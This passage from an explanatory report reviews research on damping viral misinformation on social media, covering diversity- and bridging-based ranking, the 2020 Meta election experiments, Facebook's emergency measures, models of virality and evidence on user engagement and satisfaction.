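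Of the three diversity requirements, variety among confirming sources is the closest to evidence. A platform can require it by capping a post's reach and raising the cap as independent reports confirm the post. But seemingly independent reports are often copies of one another, and when an event is new there are no reports yet. Requiring variety within each feed or among the people who like a post is easier because platforms already know what is in each feed and who liked each post.

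### Variety within one feed

The standard method, which search engineers call maximal marginal relevance, fills a feed one place at a time. In a slightly simplified form, it gives each remaining post

adjusted score = S − γ × (highest similarity to any post already chosen)

and picks the post with the highest result. S is the ordinary score, similarity runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and γ (gamma) sets how much variety matters. Suppose γ is 0.5 and there are four candidates during a wildfire.

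| Post | S | Similarity to A | Adjusted score after A is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Arsonists started the fire" | 0.90 | | |
| B: The same rumour from another account | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| C: An evacuation map | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| D: A football clip | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Post A comes first because it has the highest score and no penalty applies until a post has been chosen. D, the football clip, comes second. It resembles neither B nor C, so their scores don't change, leaving C third and B last. Without the penalty, the order would have been A, B, C, D.

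The second copy of the rumour has dropped to the bottom, but the first copy still leads the feed. If every feed used this formula, about as many people would see the rumour at least once, though they would see fewer copies of it. That may keep them from mistaking repeated copies for independent confirmation. The formula can also do harm. If post B were the sheriff's denial and the platform measured similarity by topic, the denial would come last because it covers the same topic as the rumour.

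X penalises repeated authors instead of repeated claims. *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* describes a multiplier that shrinks with each further post by the same author until it approaches a floor:

multiplier = (1 − floor) × decay^k + floor

Here k is the number of the author's posts already placed higher in that feed. In the 2023 code, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an author's first post kept its full score, the second kept 62.5% and the third 43.75%. These figures fit a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. If one account's three posts scored 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, their adjusted scores would be 0.30, 0.175 and 0.114.

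This stops one account from filling the screen, but it doesn't penalise a rumour that 50 accounts post once each. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists two more adjustments in the 2026 code: an optional diversification step and a way to give some exposure to little-seen posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. The second could give a resident's video of a fire its first viewers, but it could do the same for a rumour from an equally small account.

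Random selection is a cruder way to add variety. Researchers at the University of Rochester found that it exposed users to a broader range of perspectives and made them more open to differing views, but it doesn't distinguish supported posts from unsupported ones.

### A mixed audience as a sign of reliability

Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, tested whether news sites with politically mixed audiences are more reliable. They used browsing records for 6,890 Americans from seven periods between October 2016 and March 2019. Each person had rated their partisanship from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). The researchers measured reliability with scores out of 100 from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites' standards.

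They measured a site's diversity by the variance of its visitors' positions, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If half the visitors are at 1 and half at 7, the variance is 9. If half are at 2 and half at 6, it is 4. If everyone is at the same position, whether 7 or 4, it is zero. The measure therefore favours sites that attract both sides over sites that attract only moderates.

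A site's number of visitors had almost no correlation with its reliability (0.03). Variance in its audience's political positions correlated with reliability at 0.38 after adjusting for the average position, or 0.22 when frequent visitors counted for more. Even at 0.38, variance accounts for only about 14% of the remaining variation in reliability (0.38² ≈ 0.14). The relationship was more than four times as strong among sites with mostly Republican audiences as among those with mostly Democratic ones.

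Bhadani and colleagues then added variance to a standard recommender, which uses the habits of similar people to predict how often someone will visit a site. The new version recommended more trustworthy sites than the standard one, with the greatest improvement for people who had been visiting the least trustworthy sites. The standard version often recommended sites to these people that were less trustworthy than the ones they had visited.

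Relevance, measured by how well each version predicted visits, fell slightly, and the drop was statistically significant only for short lists of recommendations. But people mostly look at the top of a feed, so short lists matter most. The test also reordered only sites that each person had visited, so it can't show whether people would click on unfamiliar ones.

A platform could use this signal to down-rank links to sites with one-sided audiences before anyone checks a claim, including sites that no company has rated. It wouldn't help with new sites, which have no audience yet, and it otherwise has the same limits as a publisher rating. The browsing data are also more than seven years old.

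### Posts that both sides like

Bridging-based ranking applies a similar idea to individual posts, favouring those that appeal to people who usually disagree. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a simple version:

bridging score = min(p_A, p_B)

Here p_A is the share of group A that approves of a statement, and p_B is the share of the opposing group B that does. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses the same rule for any number of groups, under the name "diverse approval". Community Notes uses a more elaborate form of the rule to choose which notes to publish.

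Suppose that 90% of group A and 10% of group B like one post, while 45% of each group like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has more likes overall (50% against 45%) but a bridging score of only 0.10, compared with 0.45 for the second. A platform could use the score to withhold reach from a post until both groups like it. Most experiments have instead used bridging to choose which posts to promote.

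The largest field test is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Its 9,386 participants were Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension gave them either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives.

One alternative, Diverse Approval, replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Two other alternatives promoted posts that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also demoted insults and outrage.

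Together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Diverse Approval had no statistically significant effect on polarisation by itself, and its users spent less time on X. None of the alternatives significantly improved knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues compare their result with that of Piccardi and colleagues, published in 2025, who narrowed the gap by 2.1 points in a ten-day experiment that demoted polarising posts on X.

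*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a field experiment on Bluesky with a "diversified extremity" feed. The feed gave users a more accurate idea of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

These results are encouraging for reducing hostility, but they provide little evidence about unsupported claims. A browser extension changes only the participants' own feeds, so it can't measure how a post's total reach would change if everyone had the new ranking. Diverse Approval also used a model to predict what each party would like, so it didn't test a rule that delays amplification until users actually approve of a post.

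*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that gives more direct evidence on beliefs. The researchers had 497 people vote on 72 short posts about six topics. They then showed 995 other people three posts per topic and recorded their beliefs before and after. The bridging feed contained the posts with the most balanced ratio of conservative to liberal upvotes.

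The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants and calculated how often a group with one feed did better than a group with another. On three matters of opinion, bridging brought people closer together than a personalised engagement feed in 65% of comparisons, but it beat randomly chosen posts in only 35%. This may be partly because the measure favours a balanced ratio of upvotes over broad approval. A post with five upvotes from each side would beat one with 200 from one side and 150 from the other.

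The other three topics were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. For these, Burton and colleagues also tried a feed of posts that the other side had upvoted and the participant's own side had passed over. Individuals' beliefs were more accurate with this feed than with bridging in 59% of comparisons. The personalised engagement feed led to less accurate beliefs than any other feed, even though participants found its posts the most insightful. These averages are uncertain because there were only three topics of each kind, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) notes that the effects varied a lot from topic to topic.

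### What a guarantee of variety costs

In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024) calculated how much engagement a platform must give up to guarantee variety. Their model divides tweets into T types, and each user has a fixed probability of retweeting each type. In every round, users see tweets from the people they follow, and the platform can add up to one unit of other tweets to each feed. It chooses these additions to maximize retweets while ensuring that every user sees at least δ units of every type in the long run.

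A simple policy already limits the loss. The platform adds δ of each type and spends the rest on whichever type produces the most retweets. This costs at most (T − 1) × δ of the best possible engagement, or 15% with four types and a δ of 0.05. Baumann and colleagues prove a second limit:

loss ≤ T × δ × (1 − α ÷ β)

Here each user's average retweet probability across the types is at least α, and no single probability is above β. If α is half of β, the limit in the example falls to 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 10%. Requiring variety has little downside when people are nearly as willing to retweet other types as their favourite.

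The researchers used two sets of tweets from summer 2016 to estimate the actual loss, treating clusters of related hashtags as types. The table shows roughly how much variety a platform could guarantee for a given loss.

| Engagement given up | δ for abortion tweets (7,284 users, 4 types) | δ for gun control tweets (3,975 users, 5 types) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

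Showing equal amounts of every type would guarantee 0.25 for the abortion tweets, so giving up 5% of engagement achieves about 12% of that. The simple policy's limit would have allowed losses of 9% and 21% for the two abortion figures, so the estimated loss is about half the worst case.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* also points to a trade-off. In its 2019 field experiment on Spotify, personalised podcast recommendations increased streams by 28.90% but reduced the diversity of each person's listening by 11.51%, even though diversity across all users rose by 5.96%.

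The guarantee in Baumann and colleagues' model could expose more users to unsupported posts. If one hashtag cluster consisted mostly of rumours, the platform would have to show some of it to every user, including those who would otherwise never have seen it.

### Agreement and truth

Suppose a false story about a dog leading a family out of a wildfire appeals to 70% of each side, and a true report that a governor ignored warnings about power lines appeals to 80% of the governor's opponents and 15% of supporters. The bridging scores are 0.70 and 0.15, so the rule would promote the false story and hold back the true one.

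Bridging would probably have slowed Romero's tweet about antifa arsonists, which blamed one side's enemies. Bridging works best on rumours that divide people along the lines the platform measures, and many rumours about disasters, health and celebrities don't divide people that way.

Burton and colleagues illustrate the general point with a forecast of whether sea levels will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100. This question has a right answer, so it would be a mistake to steer people toward agreement without regard to whether they agree on the right one.

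*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) offers some evidence that agreement can increase without quality improving. It compares Community Notes before and after the programme adopted its bridging algorithm. Contributors and notes became less politically divided, but the notes' quality, measured by how helpful raters found them after adjusting for viewpoint, stayed the same. The study had no control group, and helpfulness ratings don't directly measure accuracy.

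*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant association between ambiguity and bridging in four sets of statements from Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's proposals. This seems to weaken the objection that vague statements would also do well because each side can read its own meaning into them, although proposals in an organised discussion may differ from viral posts.

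True claims that only one side likes are a harder problem. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* tests a method that reserves places for them. After selecting an opinion, the method stops counting some of that opinion's supporters, which gives people who support none of the opinions selected so far more influence on the next choice. This would protect the report about the governor, but it would protect a one-sided rumour equally well.

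A quota for sources can also lower quality. Suppose a feed must include ten links from left-leaning outlets and ten from right-leaning ones, but only four reliable outlets on one side have covered a story. The platform must then fill the other six places with weak sources or break its rule. It could avoid this by setting a minimum standard for sources first and accepting fewer links when too few meet it. In another arm of their experiment, Stray and colleagues took this approach by drawing news from 95 credible and politically diverse outlets. That feed significantly reduced polarisation, although it didn't detectably improve people's knowledge of the news.

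### Is diversity harder to fake than popularity?

The best argument for using diversity despite these problems is that it may be harder to fake than engagement. Bhadani and colleagues argue that diversity resists manipulation as long as the platform can detect fake partisan accounts, because it depends on who is in the audience rather than how much they engage.

Suppose a platform shows a post to 10,000 people on each side, and 900 on side A and 100 on side B like it. The bridging score is 0.01. If an attacker adds 1,000 fake likes from accounts that resemble side A, the number of likes doubles but the bridging score doesn't change. But if the accounts can pass as side B, that side's approval rises to 1,100 ÷ 11,000 = 10%, and the score jumps to 0.09. The attacker needs the same number of accounts in both cases, but to raise the score, those accounts need a convincing history on side B.

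*Gaming Consensus* (2026) finds, using past data from Community Notes, that accounts placed across the viewpoint scale could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings. That figure is for the main part of the algorithm alone, and X has since added a filter, developed as part of the same research, that limits such attacks.

Suppressing a good post can be easier than promoting a bad one, because the attacker only has to lower one side's approval. If 45 of 100 people on each side like a post, adding 50 accounts to side B that see it but don't like it cuts the score from 0.45 to 0.30. Community Notes has the same weakness. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated raters blocked the notes they targeted without affecting other notes, so people who read only those other notes could think the programme was working normally.

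A platform can make such attacks harder by giving less weight to unreliable raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a reputation score that drops sharply when an account votes with a partisan bloc, rates at random or gives every note the same rating. An attacker could still build a reputation by rating honestly for a while, then use it on a few important targets.

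All this evidence comes from notes, whose raters have a record the system can examine. Many people who like an ordinary post have little or no such record. If a platform counted only users with an established viewpoint, a post might have few countable supporters in its first hour. A resident's fire warning would be at a particular disadvantage, because its first supporters are likely to be neighbours, who may mostly vote the same way.

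## Does damping leave people better informed?

Damping can change how accurate a feed is, whether people believe false claims, and how much they know about the news, and it can improve one of these without improving the others. Suppose a feed contains 40 true news stories and 10 false ones in a month, and a rule removes 20 of the true stories and 8 of the false ones. The feed's accuracy rises from 80% to 91% (20 of the remaining 22 stories), but its reader learns of about half as many real events. If the reader never believed the false stories, or hears them from friends anyway, their beliefs about those claims stay the same.

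### Three months without reshares

*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) measured all three outcomes on Facebook during the 2020 US election. The experiment was part of a joint project between Meta and outside academics. The academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). The project's independent observer judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

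Facebook showed 14.6 million users an invitation to the project, and 1.3% agreed to take part. About 23,000 of them were in the reshare experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23. The researchers randomly chose some participants to see no reshared posts, whether from friends, groups or pages, while the others kept their normal feeds. Participants used Facebook much more than most people, so the researchers also weighted the results to represent all US users.

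| Outcome | Effect of removing reshares |
|---|---|
| Political news, as a share of the feed | Fell from 6.2% to between 2.5% and 3.5%, depending on the weighting |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources, as a share of the feed | Fell from 2.6% to about 1.8% |
| News knowledge | Fell by 0.07 standard deviations among participants |
| Judging whether claims were true | No detectable change |
| Polarisation and other political attitudes | No detectable change |

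The fall in news knowledge is small and would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The weighted estimate for all users was similar, at 0.05, but less certain. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshares spread some misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance they leave people better informed.

This is fairly strong evidence against removing all reshares, but weaker evidence against damping in general. The experiment removed a friend's direct share of a newspaper article along with the tenth reshare of a rumour. On Facebook, misinformation depends more on long chains of reshares than other content does, so a limit on distant reshares, which the experiment didn't test, might remove much of the misinformation and less of the news.

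The lack of change in beliefs is also less surprising given that removing reshares took away only about 8 untrustworthy posts in every 1,000. The participants made up roughly 0.01% of Facebook's US adult users, so the experiment had almost no effect on how far any rumour spread. Their friends still saw the rumours and could repeat them in person.

### Cutting untrustworthy sources directly

In a second experiment from the same project, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, 2026) tested a more selective rule that reduced what participants saw from pages, groups, accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), the experiment covered more than 15,000 users over three months and had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in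 mainstream media or polarisation.

For most people the change was again small. If 2.6% of a feed came from untrustworthy sources, a 70% cut would remove about 18 posts in every 1,000. But exposure was highly concentrated, and if 30% of someone's feed came from such sources, the same cut would remove 210. AdNews reports that the result also held among the people who had seen the most misinformation beforehand. This makes a weak treatment a less likely explanation, although three months may be too short to undo years of exposure.

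*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, warns that platforms may use the study to exonerate themselves. The study would be a poor defence because its experiment tests what happens when a few people see less misinformation on a platform that otherwise stays the same.

Larger changes to what people see have sometimes affected beliefs. Before the 2020 election, researchers paid some users to leave Facebook for six weeks. According to the summary in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026), people who left knew less about current events but were better at telling true claims from false ones. Leaving Facebook removes far more than viral posts, so the experiment can't show which part of the platform had been misleading them. It does show that news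 knowledge and accurate beliefs can move in opposite directions.

*The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026) used a custom app to hide political leaders' posts on X from randomly chosen participants. These participants saw less low-credibility and highly partisan material and became less susceptible to misinformation. The intervention is closer to a cap on a few prominent accounts than to a general limit on resharing. The result fits Tokita and colleagues' finding that large accounts, more than long chains of retweets, exposed people to popular false articles.

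Adding reliable news may also help. UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* describes a March 2024 experiment with 3,395 WhatsApp or Instagram users in France and Germany, in which more exposure to mainstream news improved people's ability to tell fact from fiction. In the United States, Stray and colleagues tested a feed that added news, but it didn't detectably improve news knowledge, so the benefit may depend on the country, the platform or the outcome measured. Still, a platform that damps reliable reports along with rumours risks losing this benefit.

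### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook changed the feed it used for comparison while the 2020 experiments were running. After the election on November 3, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the visibility of news from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes distorted one of the project's main results.

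Bagchi and colleagues challenge a companion study, also led by Guess, that gave some users a chronological feed. It reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's normal ranked feed than in the chronological one, so ranking appeared to protect users from such content. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of more than a thousand news sources. They found that the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021 than in the rest of the period they examined. Much of the ranked feed's advantage may therefore have come from the emergency measures.

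A rough calculation suggests how much. The measures could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those days and left the chronological feed alone, they lowered the ranked feed's average by about 13%. Without them, the ranked feed would have had

1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.866 ≈ 32%

less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less. Ranking would still look protective, but less so. The two studies also define "untrustworthy" differently, so this is only a guide.

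The companion study acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, which partly anticipated the objection. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat isn't enough, because the comparison feed changed during the experiment and the paper didn't report the change.

The objection applies less directly to the reshare experiment. Both of its groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures presumably affected both, and the comparison between them remains fair. But for more than half of the experiment, the researchers were removing reshares from a feed that Facebook had already damped. In an ordinary period, reshares might have carried more misinformation, and removing them might have done more good.

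The emergency measures are also one of the few examples of damping across a whole platform. Unlike the experiments, they could reduce a rumour's total spread, because they applied to everyone who might pass it on. If 10% of news views had been going to untrustworthy sources, a 24% reduction would have lowered that share to 7.6%.

This estimate has no control group, and the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did. Other events after the election may have contributed to the fall, though Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge in election rumours might have hidden part of the effect. Their data cover views of news, so they can't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

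Facebook later withdrew the measures, and some employees have said it did so to protect growth. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes the years that followed and examines whether Facebook's changes mainly affected untrustworthy sources or all news. The reshare experiment suggests that people will know less if a feed loses trustworthy news along with untrustworthy news.

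### Letting evidence build up first

Ranking posts by popularity might still help people learn if a platform did it later in a discussion. *Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022, revised June 2026) gives a mathematical argument for showing popular posts less when an issue is new and more once discussion has developed.

In the model, people arrive one at a time and want to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug works. Each person has found one story about it, which is right with probability q. They also see a feed of earlier stories, endorse some, and add their own story to the pool. A story starts with one point and gains another with each endorsement.

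The platform chooses a virality weight, V, between 0 and 1. At 0, it fills the feed with random stories. At 1, a story with twice as many points is twice as likely to appear. If correct stories hold a share x of all points, and the pool is large, each place in the feed shows a correct story with probability

p = V × x + (1 − V) × q

Take one of Dasaratha and He's examples, where q is 0.55 and each person sees seven stories and endorses three. Suppose that people endorse stories from whichever side has the majority in their feed. Each person then adds four points, one for the new story and three for the endorsements. The expected share of these points that goes to correct stories is

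(0.55 + 3 × M) ÷ 4

where M is the chance that at least four of the seven stories in the feed are right. When this share is above x, x tends to rise, and when it is below x, x tends to fall.

With a random feed, p is always 0.55 and M is 0.608, so x settles at (0.55 + 3 × 0.608) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.59. With a feed based entirely on popularity, p equals x, and the early stories matter a lot. If x is 0.40, M is only 0.29, and correct stories get (0.55 + 3 × 0.29) ÷ 4 ≈ 36% of the new points. This lowers x further, so people see even fewer correct stories. The tipping point is about 0.48, and x tends toward 0.15 below it and 0.88 above it.

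| Virality weight | Correct stories' eventual share of points |
|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 59% |
| 0.7 throughout | 83% |
| 1 throughout | 88% or 15%, depending on early luck |
| 0 at first, then 1 | 88%, almost always |

An unlucky start is common with a weight of 1 throughout. Even though 55% of stories are right, there is a 39% chance that most of the first seven are wrong. Starting with random feeds avoids this problem, because when the platform switches to popularity, x will probably be near 0.59, safely above the tipping point. Dasaratha and He prove that if the random phase is long enough, the chance of ending up close to the better outcome approaches 1 as the number of people grows. No fixed weight has a steady state with a higher share of correct points than that outcome.

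People in the model can also learn from popularity, because an endorsed story carries information about the other stories its endorsers saw. This is why the share rises from 59% to 88%. A platform that always ignored popularity would lose this benefit.

However, the table shows that a constant weight of 0.7 achieves most of the gain, and the bad outcome appears only when the weight reaches about 0.76. This threshold depends on the quality of the stories and the size of the feed, and the risk jumps once the weight passes it. In Dasaratha and He's simulations with feeds of six, eight or ten stories, more than 22% of runs ended with mostly false stories in people's feeds at every weight tested above the threshold. This happened even though the simulated readers knew about the danger and adjusted for it. A platform that can't estimate the threshold therefore has a good reason to start with a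 low weight.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. Each new story is independent of the others and more likely to be right than wrong. People want to endorse true stories, know how the platform chooses their feed, and reason correctly about it. Stories also stay intact as they spread, unlike the messages in Jackson and colleagues' model.

The assumption about early stories is the most important one for rumours. If q were 0.45 instead of 0.55, x would reach about 0.41 in the random phase, then fall to about 0.12 after the switch to popularity. The same would happen if many early posts copied one mistaken source. During the Oregon fires, most people posting about arsonists had no independent information, so waiting for more posts would have produced more repetition. A platform would do better to end the first phase when independent reports arrive than after a fixed number of posts.

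The rule would also have to apply to a whole topic, since its purpose is to let different stories about the same question compete. A platform would therefore need to recognise when two posts concern the same question. Early readers would also get a less accurate feed than later ones. That may be acceptable for a question like whether a drug works, but when the question is which evacuation route to take, early readers most need the answer.

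### Do heavier users believe more false claims?

If viral falsehoods strongly affected beliefs, people who spend more time on social media might be worse at recognising them. In a paper published in September 2026, Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in two groups of Americans. One group answered five surveys around the 2020 election, and the other answered seven about COVID-19 between December 2020 and June 2021. They had device-tracking data for 624 people in the first group and 1,010 in the second.

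Before each survey, the researchers identified news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media, and wrote short statements based on the true and false ones. Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers turned these ratings into a score for telling true from false, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was about 0.75.

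Li and colleagues found no significant link in the tracking data between this score and use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram. The result was the same for people who called a platform their most important source of news. In the self-reported data, more time on YouTube was associated with slightly better scores in both groups, as was more time on Twitter in the COVID-19 group. They suspect that these small links reflect errors in self-reporting.

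This is good evidence against a large, general effect of spending time on social media. The repeated surveys let the researchers compare people with themselves over time, which removes many fixed differences between heavy and light users. The study also tested people on claims that were circulating, including true ones, so doubting everything wouldn't earn a high score.

This is weaker evidence about damping, which could change the posts people see without changing how long they spend on Facebook. The tracking data recorded time spent but not the posts people saw, and an hour might include dozens of rumours or none. Facebook's emergency measures also overlapped with both sets of surveys, so some of the Facebook use took place while the platform was suppressing untrustworthy news.

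Comparing heavier and lighter use can also miss a platform's role in spreading a rumour. The statements came from stories that had already spread widely, so people who rarely use social media could have heard them from relatives or on television. If a rumour starts online and then reaches everyone, it can mislead heavy and light users equally, and the study would then find no link.

### What ranking does to the supply of posts

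Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes a broader criticism of research on individual users. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and people who post learn from this which messages spread. Over time, this changes the posts available to everyone. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with evolution, and argues that it can damage the supply of information even when short experiments find little persuasion.

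An example shows why those experiments would miss the effect. Suppose that 5 of every 100 posts in a normal feed are false, and an experiment hides 70% of the false posts from one user in 10,000. That user now sees 1.5 false posts instead of 5. The people who write false posts lose only 0.007% of their audience, so they have no reason to change what they post. If the platform hid the same share from everyone, these writers would lose 70% of their audience. If they responded by writing a third fewer false posts, the number in each feed would fall further, from 1.5 to 1. The experiment would detect only the drop from 5 to 1.5.

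Some evidence supports the learning step. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) describes how users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn positive feedback even when inaccurate. Ceylan and Wood's own research suggests that adding a reward for accuracy can reduce misinformation while people remain engaged. Stray and colleagues similarly expect their alternative feeds to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would have different incentives.

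Clementson's article is a commentary, so it explains how the supply could change but doesn't measure how much it does. It also doesn't rule out direct effects on users. Clementson cites a recent experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues in which the ranked feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram did not find such a shift.

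Changes in what people post could also make damping less useful. People whose posts lose reach may rewrite the same claims to suit the new rule, as people seeking replies already do on X. And if a rule reduces the audience for all news, news organisations will have less reason to post on the platform. The reshare experiment would then understate the long-term loss of news knowledge, because news organisations had no reason to change what they posted for its 23,000 participants.

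## What does damping do to user experience, and will platforms adopt it?

A platform is unlikely to keep a damping rule that drives users away or costs too much money. Most of the evidence on how users respond comes from experiments that changed feeds in other ways, such as removing reshares or hiding hostile posts. Nobody seems to have published a test of how people experience a circuit breaker or a ceiling on unsupported claims.

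### Time, clicks and return visits

In the 2020 Facebook experiment that removed reshares, participants clicked on and reacted to fewer posts. In the companion study, participants with the normal ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, while those with a chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced time on Facebook by about 21% (1 − 1.37 ÷ 1.73).

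The results from X are less clear. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 in which moving people from a chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement. Moving people the other way had a mild effect that wasn't statistically significant, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). In that paper's own simulation, switching everyone to a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in a third of the runs. This evidence suggests that engagement usually declines with a chronological feed, though Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that it always does, according to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026).

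Hiding hostile posts also reduces use. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube in summer 2022. For six weeks, a browser extension hid posts and comments that a model predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, and participants saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. A combined index of engagement across the three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations.

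Return visits may matter more to a platform than time spent on any one day. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world", then demoted those posts. People saw fewer of them but opened Facebook less often. The company then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Visits no longer fell, and Facebook adopted that version, although it left more of the objectionable posts in feeds.

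*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) reviews the public evidence on user retention. It finds strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. Adding measures of quality, or asking people which posts they want, can increase retention further. A platform could therefore lose some clicks in the first weeks of a new rule and still improve retention over a year, but most academic experiments are too short to detect this.

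### What users say they want

Engagement is a poor measure of satisfaction because people often react to posts they would rather not have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

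Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones, which would move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets, which would move a typical one to about the 43rd percentile. The ranked tweets also expressed much more anger. Yet Twitter's internal tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

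A separate survey of 4,120 people, run by the same team as the experiment that hid hostile posts, supports a similar conclusion. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts again, to measure how unpleasant they found the task. The results were mixed, and some toxic posts drew more clicks while making people worse off.

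Suppose one rule removes an argument that a user would have spent 20 minutes on and regretted, and another removes a cousin's reshared photographs that the user would have enjoyed for two minutes. The first rule reduces engagement ten times as much, but only the second makes the user's experience worse. A fall in engagement is a bad sign when satisfaction also falls, or when people look elsewhere for what they have lost. Participants in the toxicity experiment may have done the latter, since they spent more time on other platforms, such as Reddit.

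Some altered feeds have scored well on user satisfaction. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) gives further results from the Bluesky experiment, which involved 2,000 users over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The "diversified extremity" feed showed fewer posts from the most prolific accounts and made toxic posts less likely to appear. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users with an engagement-ranked feed did. Posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly between the feeds. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may be unusually receptive to this kind of feed.

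Users of Diverse Approval, one of the alternative feeds studied by Stray and colleagues, spent less time on X, although the paper's title includes the phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement". Ranking posts by what users say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked users' tweets by their own ratings, the feed became less angry and partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

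None of these experiments damped posts for lack of evidence. Untrustworthy sources supply only a small part of most people's feeds, so a rule that damped only those sources' posts would probably change the typical person's experience very little. A rule triggered by how fast a post spreads would affect many more posts.

### Who loses reach

Small accounts depend most on amplification. If an account with 200 followers reaches 10,000 people, at least 98% of its reach comes from resharing or recommendations. A newspaper with 200,000 followers could reach the same number through its followers alone. A rule that stopped all amplification would remove nearly all of the small account's reach but might not reduce the newspaper's. A cap on views per share would instead limit large accounts, while Li and Gao's gate would favour them.

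How damping affects campaigners depends on how the platform ranks their posts now. X's ranked feed showed users more activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia's summary of the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Weakening X's recommendations would therefore probably shift some reach from activists to news organisations. A human rights group that documents an attack before any reporter arrives would lose reach, just as a group spreading a rumour about an attack would.

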